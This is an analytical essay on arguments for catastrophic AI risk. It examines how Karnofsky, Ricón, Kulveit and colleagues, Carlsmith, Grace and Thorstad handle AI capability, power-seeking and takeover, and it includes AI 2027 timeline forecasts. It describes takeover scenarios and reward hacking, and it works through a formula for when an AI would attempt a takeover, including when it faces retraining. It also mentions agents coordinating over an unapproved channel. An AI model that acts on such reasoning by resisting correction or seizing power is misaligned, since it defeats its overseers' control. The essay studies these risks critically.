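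Every AI in Karnofsky's argument has roughly human ability throughout, if that includes the ability of very skilled humans, but the group becomes superhuman. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, and 300 million coordinated AIs of expert ability might do that together even though none could alone. Karnofsky's argument doesn't need any single AI to be superhuman, but it may still need a superhuman opponent. He gets from human-level AIs to a superhuman group with a premise about copying, which he states and supports with numbers that others can check. The verdict is therefore "bridged", although the argument is weaker if the developer has enough computing power for only 30,000 copies.

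He didn't fall back on the economic claim either. In the same essay he wrote that if unemployment and misinformation were the biggest dangers from AI, he would probably still be working on global poverty. Someone using the economic claim as a motte would be unlikely to play down its importance.

### Is an AI that thinks a hundred times faster still human-level?

Ricón thought Karnofsky was essentially right about the danger, but that the size of the population didn't matter because one sufficiently capable system would be enough. He had noticed that writers on AI risk said much more about why an AI might turn against people than about how it would win. When they did discuss how, they often assumed that the AI would have advanced nanotechnology, could improve itself repeatedly, or could talk anyone into anything. Ricón found these scenarios hard to take seriously because they might run into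 physical limits that nobody had thought through.

He therefore ruled out all three. His AI can persuade people only as well as the best human con artist, and it starts out close to as capable as it will ever be. It also can't make any scientific discovery that would radically increase its power. To keep the question narrow, he gave it a hostile goal, making the Earth uninhabitable, and assumed safety research had failed. He left it the advantages of speed, memory and better planning.

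Ricón did this on the principle that an argument shouldn't use more premises than its conclusion needs. This is close to the opposite of a motte-and-bailey, because he gave up the claims he found hardest to defend before anybody attacked them, and then asked what still followed.

He concluded that such an AI could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time. To explain why, he asked readers to imagine a version of Google whose employees share thoughts by telepathy, remember as much as they like, and think a hundred times faster than other people. Real companies lose a lot of time to meetings, management and staff turnover, but this one would lose almost none.

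The telepathic Google and the AI it stands for are both above human level. Ricón defined the AI as having a picture of the world "vastly more accurate than that of a human", at least in the areas that matter when competing for resources. He suggested imagining that it can do anything a human mind can do, but 100 times faster and with better planning.

An AI that runs day and night for a year at 100 times human speed does 876,000 hours of human thinking, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year 438 years. Even if a person could have each of those thoughts, no person could get as much done by the same deadline. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several powers of ten. Ricón's AI is two powers of ten faster, so it is at least a borderline case.

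Speed may be the least important of an AI's advantages. If half the time in a project is spent thinking and the other half waiting for experiments, deliveries and other people, thinking 100 times faster only about doubles the project's speed (1 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98). Ricón accepted a version of this point from the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that nobody can cure cancer just by thinking about it. Ricón also doubted that an AI without nanotechnology could gain much of an advantage unless it had human help or many robots.

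The argument then depends mostly on better planning, which requires more than doing human things faster. Ricón had in mind plans too complex for people to make in a reasonable time. Yet he was sceptical about how far anyone can predict events. No intelligence can predict a fair coin toss, and he expected large social changes to be about as predictable to an AI as to a very clever person with good computers. This fits poorly with an AI whose picture of the world is "vastly more accurate" than ours. He could reply that a small edge is often enough to win, as it is in chess or on the stock market, but that reply doesn't require the AI's picture to be vastly more accurate.

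This AI still falls well short of superintelligence in Bostrom's usual sense, and Ricón accepted that it might be unable to write poetry. Its danger also depends on its surroundings. He thought an AI in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle couldn't do anything interesting, and one sent back to seventeenth-century London might not achieve much either. It would become dangerous in a society where anyone can rent computers more or less anonymously and people deal with each other through screens.

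Ricón's argument is rated "constant" because he said how capable the AI was and used the same AI throughout. That AI is superhuman, though his wording sometimes hides this. In an appendix, he called Karnofsky's scenario, in which "even human-level AI could pose a problem", the same one he'd had in mind, and added that one well-arranged pile of computers with "at least human-level intelligence" would be enough. A reader who remembered only that phrase might wrongly think he had shown that a single AI about as able as a person could threaten everybody. Such an AI would be like one more competent person with an internet connection, and the world already has billions of those, some of them hostile. An argument that cites Ricón as evidence about human-level AI is gapped unless it adds either the speed and planning of his AI or the copies in Karnofsky's scenario.

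### Losing influence without a fight

Karnofsky and Ricón imagined AIs that set out to defeat us. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks the reliability of today's AI agents lags too far behind their abilities for a sudden takeover. But that gap won't last. Skorburg expects that making AI reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around it, and worries more about this change than about AI rebelling.

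Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the fullest case for a danger of this kind. Their argument needs no hostile AI and no coordinated grab for power. It has four main steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work.
2. AI will replace people in almost all of this work, because those who go on relying on people will lose to competitors who don't.
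3. Once these systems no longer need people, they will drift away from what people want, and trouble in one will spread to the others.
4. So people will permanently lose their influence over the future, and may even lose the means to stay alive.

The second half of line 1 is the original part. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century. People have money to buy coffee mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, the money by default goes elsewhere, and businesses no longer have a reason to supply those people with coffee.

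They argue similarly about states. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices, so it can't mistreat them too badly, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order. This dependence is weaker in countries that live on oil revenue, so their governments can give citizens less attention. Culture has had a safeguard too, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AIs can keep an ideology going, it could do people far more harm and still survive.

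The obvious remedies may also make matters worse. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everybody with the proceeds, people will depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. All this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

The capability claim needs care, because Kulveit and colleagues describe it in two ways. They say that the danger could come from "incremental" improvements, without "any single transformative advance". That sounds like an argument about AI not much better than today's. But they also describe machines that compete with or outperform people across nearly all cognitive work, and their simplified model of the transition ends with no tasks left that only people can do. (In that model wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.)

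The two descriptions are compatible, since "incremental" describes how AI improves and the rest describes the end result. If AI gets no better than it is in 2026, governments will still need human soldiers and taxpayers, companies will still need human staff, and the process in line 3 won't start. On this account, small improvements are dangerous only if they continue until people are no longer needed.

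The AI at that destination doesn't have to be smarter than people. An AI that does an accountant's job equally well at a tenth of the price will replace the accountant. Some of the worst outcomes in the paper do require AI that surpasses people, such as financial markets too fast for people to take part in and laws too complicated for them to understand. Line 4 doesn't depend on those outcomes. The verdict on capability is "bridged", because competition serves as the bridging premise and Kulveit and colleagues defend that premise at length. Someone who cited the paper to tell an audience that even slightly better chatbots could end human control, and left out the rest of the argument, would be making a gapped argument.

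Competition may not be as irresistible as they suggest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario and similar ones contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. Jedlička expects conflict over AI to begin well before the technology is finished, since people also respond to what they think is coming.

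This is a good objection, but Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated it. They asked whether people would notice and stop the process, and answered "Not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and because AI could help a state to suppress protest. So the disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes and mutinies work only while employers need workers and armies need soldiers. If people object early, they still have the power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Jedlička doesn't conclude that such a future would be peaceful, and a major social conflict might prevent gradual disempowerment but still be a disaster.

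### From disempowerment to extinction

An argument that passes the test on capability can still shift between outcomes. *Levels of Doom*, a forum post, distinguishes three: a good future in which people keep real power, a future in which they survive without it, and extinction. "Doom" can mean either of the last two. Many people already feel they have little power over the world but are all right, so they may not consider the second outcome doom.

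The post describes a motte-and-bailey. Someone worried about extinction, the bailey, frames the argument as one about existential risk, which is easier to defend because it covers disempowerment "or worse". Similarly, an enthusiast who wants superintelligence for its own sake may defend it as a practical source of abundance and treat the question of who ends up in control as a detail.

The shift can be large. If someone gives a 30% chance to disempowerment or worse, the chance of extinction could be anything from zero to 30%.

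Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for most of their paper. In "relative" disempowerment people stay rich but lose their share of power, and in "absolute" disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs. As an invented example, suppose the economy grows to 200 times its present size and people receive 1% of the income. They have lost nearly all their economic power, yet together they have twice as much money as now. If competition from AIs also made land, energy and food ten times as expensive, they could buy a fifth as much of them as today. Many would then go hungry, which would be absolute disempowerment.

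Extinction requires still more. Suppose a tenth of today's output would be enough to keep everyone alive. At today's prices, that is 0.05% of an economy 200 times as large. For humanity to die out, whoever controlled that economy would have to leave people less than this share, or necessities would have to become far more expensive.

*Levels of Doom* raises the possibility that some AIs will care about humanity just enough to preserve it, at least for a while. If so, the case for extinction fails, but much of the case for disempowerment survives. The opposite view is that competition would eventually take away even the 0.05% left to people, because anyone who spared land and energy for them would lose to someone who didn't. This would require competition so fierce that no law, monopoly or charitable owner could protect a tiny share for very long. Oil states are mixed evidence. They show that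 a government can neglect its citizens' wishes when it doesn't need their taxes, but many of them also pay their citizens generously.

Kulveit and colleagues do explain how disempowerment could lead to human deaths. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws part of their scenario as a flowchart, in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. It also notes that society could prevent this outcome by making sure that people's needs are met even if they have no work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this relies on a state with little reason to keep its promises. Their argument shows that disempowerment could become deadly, but not that it probably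 would, and they say only that extinction "could plausibly" follow.

The argument supports the conclusion that humans could be permanently disempowered, but offers only thin support for the further claim that this would lead to extinction. The paper hedges that last step, so it doesn't shift between the two claims. The distinction is lost when other people shorten the argument. In October 2026, the CBS News headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* applied the word "doom" to gradual disempowerment, though people also use that word for stories in which everybody dies. Someone who read only the headline could easily suppose that the case for losing influence was a case for extinction.

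The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the stronger claim openly. In a forecast that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all of these. Most of that probability falls between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the decade after. The estimate may be far too high, but it is an estimate of extinction, so showing that people will lose influence would not be enough to defend it.

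## Arguments from power-seeking

Karnofsky left open why his AIs would turn against people, and Ricón simply assumed that his had a hostile goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argued that AIs might do so because power will often help an AI with slightly wrong objectives to achieve them, and an AI that can plan may therefore seek power. Carlsmith set out the argument in numbered premises and gave each a probability.

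### The AI in the argument

Carlsmith's argument is about systems with three properties:

- advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military or political strategy
- agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world
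- strategic awareness: its model is accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people

He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo counts as a planner on his definition, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

Carlsmith defines capability by the tasks a system can do, and his definition doesn't match any of the usual terms. An AI that disempowered everybody would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, but Carlsmith points out that this is the result he is trying to forecast, so he can't include it in the definition of the cause. He also doesn't require any particular rate of economic growth. An APS system doesn't have to be a superintelligence or an AGI either, since it could be superhuman at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at physics.

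He acknowledges that the low bar includes some systems that might not be very threatening, even collectively. He knew of no capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists. A low bar makes it easier to believe that APS systems will arrive, but harder to believe that they could defeat us.

### Six premises and their prices

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them as it goes.

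| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
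| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's first estimate was about 5%, which he called highly unstable. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase, because if premise 1 were certain and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 0.051 / 0.65, or about 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about one of the later premises, or about catastrophes that don't depend on them.

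The same calculation shows how giving each premise its own probability guards against a motte-and-bailey. Everything the speaker in the invented debate said about software and investment is evidence for premise 1, or at most premise 2. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, even conclusive evidence for premise 1 would raise the total by less than three percentage points. A listener who accepts that powerful AI is coming, but gives premise 5 only a 10% chance because governments would fight back, gets a total of 1.3% and can see that the disagreement is about premise 5.

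A known weakness of long chains of premises is that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

Premise 5 makes the largest step in the argument, from a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, to the end of human control. Carlsmith says that outperforming the best individual workers doesn't mean outperforming the best organisations, which would have good technology and probably trustworthy AI of their own. He lists possible limits on a power-seeking system, including shortages of computing power, the difficulty of hiding a laboratory, and other AIs with other aims. Grace makes a similar point with the Manhattan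 Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years. Someone who expects a slightly superhuman mind to invent better weapons alone confuses what a person can do with what a society can do. These are good reasons to doubt that one APS system could end human control, but premise 5 allows for many acting at once.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. He distinguishes five versions of that idea, including an intelligence explosion and a single system that repeatedly improves itself, and assumes none of them.

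Carlsmith's report shifts from APS systems to a different kind of AI in two places. Before the six premises, it gives a "backdrop picture" in which building agents *much more intelligent* than humans is playing with fire. The APS definition sets a lower bar, and Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the picture may require AI to take over more of human thinking than the definition does. Also, one of the few data points he offers for premise 1 is Cotra's forecast, which gave transformative AI a better than 65% chance by 2070. Cotra was forecasting software that could speed up growth, which needn't plan or understand power. This second gap matters little, since Carlsmith also based his own 65% estimate for premise 1 on other evidence and invited readers to substitute their own figure.

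### How strongly would an AI pursue its goals?

Assigning each premise its own probability doesn't help if a word changes meaning between premises, or between a premise and the reasons for it. Grace thinks this may have happened with "goal-directed".

Grace examines an argument similar to Carlsmith's. It first gives reasons to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed: such systems are useful, training may produce them by accident, and inconsistent agents may have reason to make themselves more consistent. It then argues that most goals would be deadly. This step works well for a utility maximiser, a machine that always does whatever it expects to score highest on one fixed measure of outcomes. Such a machine has some reason to seek control of almost everything. A maximiser that aims to make everything red and another that aims to make everything a cube could in principle settle for red cubes,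 but they would still fight over the energy to make them.

The reasons in the first step may support only something milder than a maximiser. Grace imagines a robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. The robot reliably brings about an outcome, but it would never look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it pushes it to become more single-minded. If maximisers are as hard to use safely as the argument claims, buyers might well prefer machines like this, and developers would have a commercial reason to stop well short of maximisers. Many employers would similarly rather have staff who follow the rules than staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

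Grace also doubts that a machine with inconsistent preferences would necessarily make them consistent. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

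In the test's terms, Grace has found a possible gap, because the AI is equally capable in both steps but "goal-directed" may have a weak sense in the first and a strong sense in the second. The pressure towards stronger goals might be enough to close that gap. Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no way to think it overwhelmingly likely.

This criticism applies only partly to Carlsmith's report. He doesn't assume that APS systems maximise anything, or that their objectives are simple, constant or long-term. The tidying robot isn't an APS system, because it doesn't plan. The 20% chance he gives to premise 2 being false includes the possibility that the economy will run mostly on such machines.

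Another of Grace's examples is harder for Carlsmith to answer. An AI tries to make Walmart profitable, drawing up strategic plans and forecasting what competitors will do, but never considers manipulating everybody's brains, because nobody designed it to. This could easily be an APS system. Carlsmith discusses a very similar case, an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly plans to send power only to town A, yet never considers seizing control. He agrees that this is possible and would be great news, but he calls it "a delicate dance", since the system would have to understand that power would help and consistently ignore the fact. He also accepts that training will select against any power-seeking that developers can see. He and Grace therefore mostly disagree about how hard it is to build such a system, and neither offers a measurement of that difficulty.

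In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) collect the replies to doubts of this kind. Developers may deliberately build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are well suited to complicated real-world tasks, and training on those tasks may produce goals even if nobody intends it. The researcher Eric Drexler, however, argues that people can and should build advanced AI without such goals. The replies in the review are good reasons to expect AIs with goals, but they don't answer Grace's question about how strongly those AIs would pursue them.

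### Three strengths of instrumental convergence

Carlsmith bases much of premises 3 and 4 on instrumental convergence, and warned that people might "conflate weaker vs. stronger concepts" at different points in the reasoning. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the leading arguments establish only the weaker ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

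- Goal Realization: certain things, such as resources and power, would make a wide range of final goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

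Goal Realization, the weak form, is hard to deny. But Goal Pursuit doesn't automatically follow from it, because an agent can have several goals at once. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The last claim is much stronger still, since most people pursue a salary but very few pursue world domination.

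Bostrom's 2012 statement of the thesis joins the first two claims with the word "implying". Thorstad observes that several later statements, including the one in the review by Bales and colleagues, give only the first. Bales and colleagues define instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals are *useful* for many final goals, then write that this "seems to suggest" that many AIs will adopt them. By hedging, they acknowledge the gap between a subgoal being useful and AIs adopting it, but the hedge doesn't justify the inference.

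### The defence from misalignment

One of the most common arguments for the strong form is that people will soon deploy many misaligned AIs, and that misaligned AIs would probably seek enough power to disempower us.

Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is far too broad a term. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, and it would be unsurprising if companies deployed something like that. The second step requires an AI that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or that wants something else so much that this outweighs its concern for them. Evidence that AIs will have slightly wrong values doesn't establish that their values will be wrong to this degree.

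Much of the evidence comes from small errors. Developers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which developers had trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks we can learn little from such failures about systems that have learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and explained that the point was to save lives and prevent suffering.

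This is a fair reply to stories in which a highly intelligent machine takes an instruction too literally, but it is weaker evidence about motives. Carlsmith had already written that he expected advanced systems to understand what we want, and that the main difficulty is getting them to *pursue* it. A model that cared about people would give the reassuring answer, but so would one that was hiding its aims. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower us would be unlikely to tell us. The OpenAI agents that METR found cooperating over an unapproved message board were also language models. They show that understanding human rules well doesn't guarantee obedience, though using a message board is far less serious than disempowering people.

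Bales and colleagues argue that developers may miss errors because no one can train a system on every situation it will meet. Bad behaviour may therefore first appear after deployment, too late for developers' good intentions to prevent it. This supports the claim that people will deploy misaligned AI, but it leaves open how badly misaligned that AI will be, which is Thorstad's strongest point.

### The defence from theorems

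Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which several later theorems extend. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power it has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, an agent has power when it is well placed to get whatever it might want.

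Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power in this sense, and that moving towards them tends to be the best policy. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three spots and stay in whichever it likes best. Across all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four places, the highest reward is in the room three quarters of the time, and in those cases a patient agent would avoid shutdown.

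Thorstad raises three objections. The first is that the theorem is about the wrong thing. An agent's resistance to being switched off helps explain why we couldn't stop a hostile AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would be hostile. The meaning of "power" has also changed, because an agent well placed to save the whales has plenty of power in the theorem's sense but threatens nobody. Turner and colleagues suggest that the best policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they call this a conjecture.

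His second objection uses a trick he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 97 times out of 100. Either most agents would choose to count sheep, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or a clever agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, in which case counting states was never a reliable way to predict what it would do.

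The third and most fundamental objection is that training doesn't pick an AI's values at random. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. If you shuffled the values he puts on these outcomes, most of the results would favour a crime, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't set his values at random. Carlsmith has since made much the same point with an example he credits to Garfinkel: your car probably works, even though most arrangements of its parts wouldn't.

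Defenders can answer that car makers know how to put a car together, whereas nobody knows how to put chosen values into an AI. Bales and colleagues suggest that both sides should say more about the goals future systems will actually have. They make the same criticism of the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's results against instrumental convergence, which assume that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible ones. An AI may also seek power because somebody told it to, in which case the argument doesn't need instrumental convergence.

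### What Carlsmith conceded

Thorstad had separated the first two claims on his blog in 2023. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024) listed him among several people who had pushed back on instrumental convergence for reasons similar to Carlsmith's new ones. Carlsmith now thought that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over the world very easily, almost certainly successfully, and in many different ways. Most of these arguments barely address the choice facing a less powerful AI, and he called his own earlier report "somewhat guilty" of this.

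The choice is easy to write down in a simplified form. Say an AI values a successful takeover at S, a failed one at F, and the best it can do without trying at B. If *p* is its chance of success, trying is worthwhile only if

*p* × S + (1 − *p*) × F > B, which means *p* > (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose an AI values seizing power at S = 100, trying and failing at F = 0, and doing its job at B = 90. It should try to seize power only if its chance of success is above 90%. An AI that nobody could stop would try, while one with the same goals and a 50% chance would keep working. If developers were about to retrain the second AI and B fell to 20, it would try too. An AI might also refuse to lie or kill to gain power, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that such inhibitions would be harder to get around if the AI had only a few routes to power.

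An AI's capability therefore affects whether it will want to seize power as well as whether it can. Someone may define the AI modestly, as Carlsmith did, and still picture a nearly unstoppable machine when judging what it would be motivated to do. A table of probabilities would not reveal that the premise about goals assumes a more capable AI than the definition does. Grace had also noticed this link between capability and motivation. Ruling the universe would help with most people's goals, including romantic ones, but it would take so much effort that no sensible person considers it. Whether it would take little enough effort for an AI to consider it is a quantitative question.

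In 2021, Carlsmith considered the effort it takes to gain power. He wrote that few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. But this doesn't answer Thorstad's bank example, because picking up the cheque hurts nobody.

Carlsmith has a better answer in how his premises fit together. Thorstad restates them without their conditions and probabilities, and says they need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a *wide range* of agents would be *likely* to go too far. Carlsmith's estimate requires less. If people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, he puts the chance of disempowerment at 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 10%. Only some systems need to go wrong, and premise 5 counts their combined effects, so disempowerment could come from many AIs each taking a little more freedom or money than anyone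 intended.

But the 10% figure also needs support. If Thorstad is right that the usual reasons establish only small misalignments, a reader should assign lower probabilities to premises 3, 4 and 5. Halving each of them would reduce the total from 5.1% to about 0.6%.

### Carlsmith's argument and its short versions

The verdict on Carlsmith's argument is "bridged". An APS system, by definition, only has to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, while the conclusion requires systems that can together overcome everyone. Carlsmith makes that step explicit in Premise 5 and defends it, though he gives it less than even odds. His step from bad objectives to dangerous power-seeking is weaker, because part of the support for it came from imagining a more capable AI than the one he had defined. He acknowledged this publicly, which is the opposite of retreating to a safe claim and then quietly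 returning to the stronger one.

Short versions of the argument usually drop the probabilities first. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* breaks the case into five claims. The first is that humans will likely build advanced AI with long-term goals, and the second is that such AIs "may be inclined to seek power and aim to disempower humanity". The second combines two claims that Thorstad lists separately, as his second and third. The word "may" makes it easy to accept, but claims about what may happen support only the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible. Anyone who repeats the list without further reasons and concludes that disempowerment is likely leaves a gap in the argument.

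An even shorter version argues that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI would control ours. Carlsmith found this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to shape human evolution, whereas people will have considerable control over how they build AI. The comparison doesn't specify how much more intelligent the AI has to be, and a speaker who has defended claims only about APS systems can't assume that the AI would exceed us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees.

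The shortest version is that an AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Its premise is Goal Realization, but its conclusion needs something much closer to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so the argument is gapped however capable the AI is. A speaker could repair it by explaining why the AI would care so little about what happens to people. Assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over with very little effort or risk would also help, but the speaker would then have to defend the claim that somebody will build such an AI.

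## Arguments that reach or assume superintelligence openly

Some writers argue that AI will become far more capable than any person, and describe how. Others ask what would happen if somebody built such an AI, without forecasting whether anybody will. Both groups discuss superintelligence openly, so anyone who accuses them of a motte-and-bailey has to identify a shift other than the one between claims about AI's economic effects and claims about superintelligence.

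### AI that builds better AI

The best-known account of how AI could get that far is *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander co-wrote with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe it as a takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

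1. AI companies will automate programming, and then the rest of AI research.
2. AI researchers will improve AI faster than people can, and each improvement will make them better researchers.
3. So AI will go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within a year or so.
4. If developers still can't give such an AI the goals they intend, it could take control from us.

Line 2 is the bridging premise. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on how quickly AI research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the research that AIs do in a month. If the second doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the first, it takes nine months (1.5 / 2 of a year). If it needs 2.5 times as much, it takes fifteen months.

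| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 3.8 years |
| twice as much | 10 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 33 years |

Research gets harder in every row, but progress speeds up only in the first. Doubling times in that row shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the point where it reaches infinity is a singularity. Nothing real can reach infinity, and Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems usually flattens out at some limit long before that, but nobody knows where the limit is for automated AI research.

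So a sceptic can accept line 1 and reject line 3 by saying that research gets harder too quickly.

### The November 2026 forecast

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI progress much. They define this as, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

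Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

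They stressed that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when the staff work faster. If progress grew with the square root of the work done, for example, employees would have to become 1.7² ≈ 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

They then estimated in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

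| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

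The results are close together but not independent. Much of the evidence comes from one company, and some of it is employees' opinions of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic. When they also required their model to match a smaller speed-up in May, it gave a later date than February. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

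The group's other evidence is mixed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Yet by November the group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be true, because benchmark scores and research speed-up are different measures of progress.

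Readers also have to distinguish between the group's milestones. An AI that replaces AI researchers might be poor at law or medicine, and one that narrowly beats the top expert in every field isn't superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which requires it to "greatly exceed" human performance. Lifland and colleagues also describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which sounds like a lower bar, since most white-collar workers aren't top experts. Quoting their 35–65% as the chance of superintelligence before 2028 would leave out the last part of the takeoff, from an earlier milestone to superintelligence.

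### Google DeepMind's evidence

A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

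This was true even though its engineers used AI heavily. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites the company's safety report, which found that AI was writing over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

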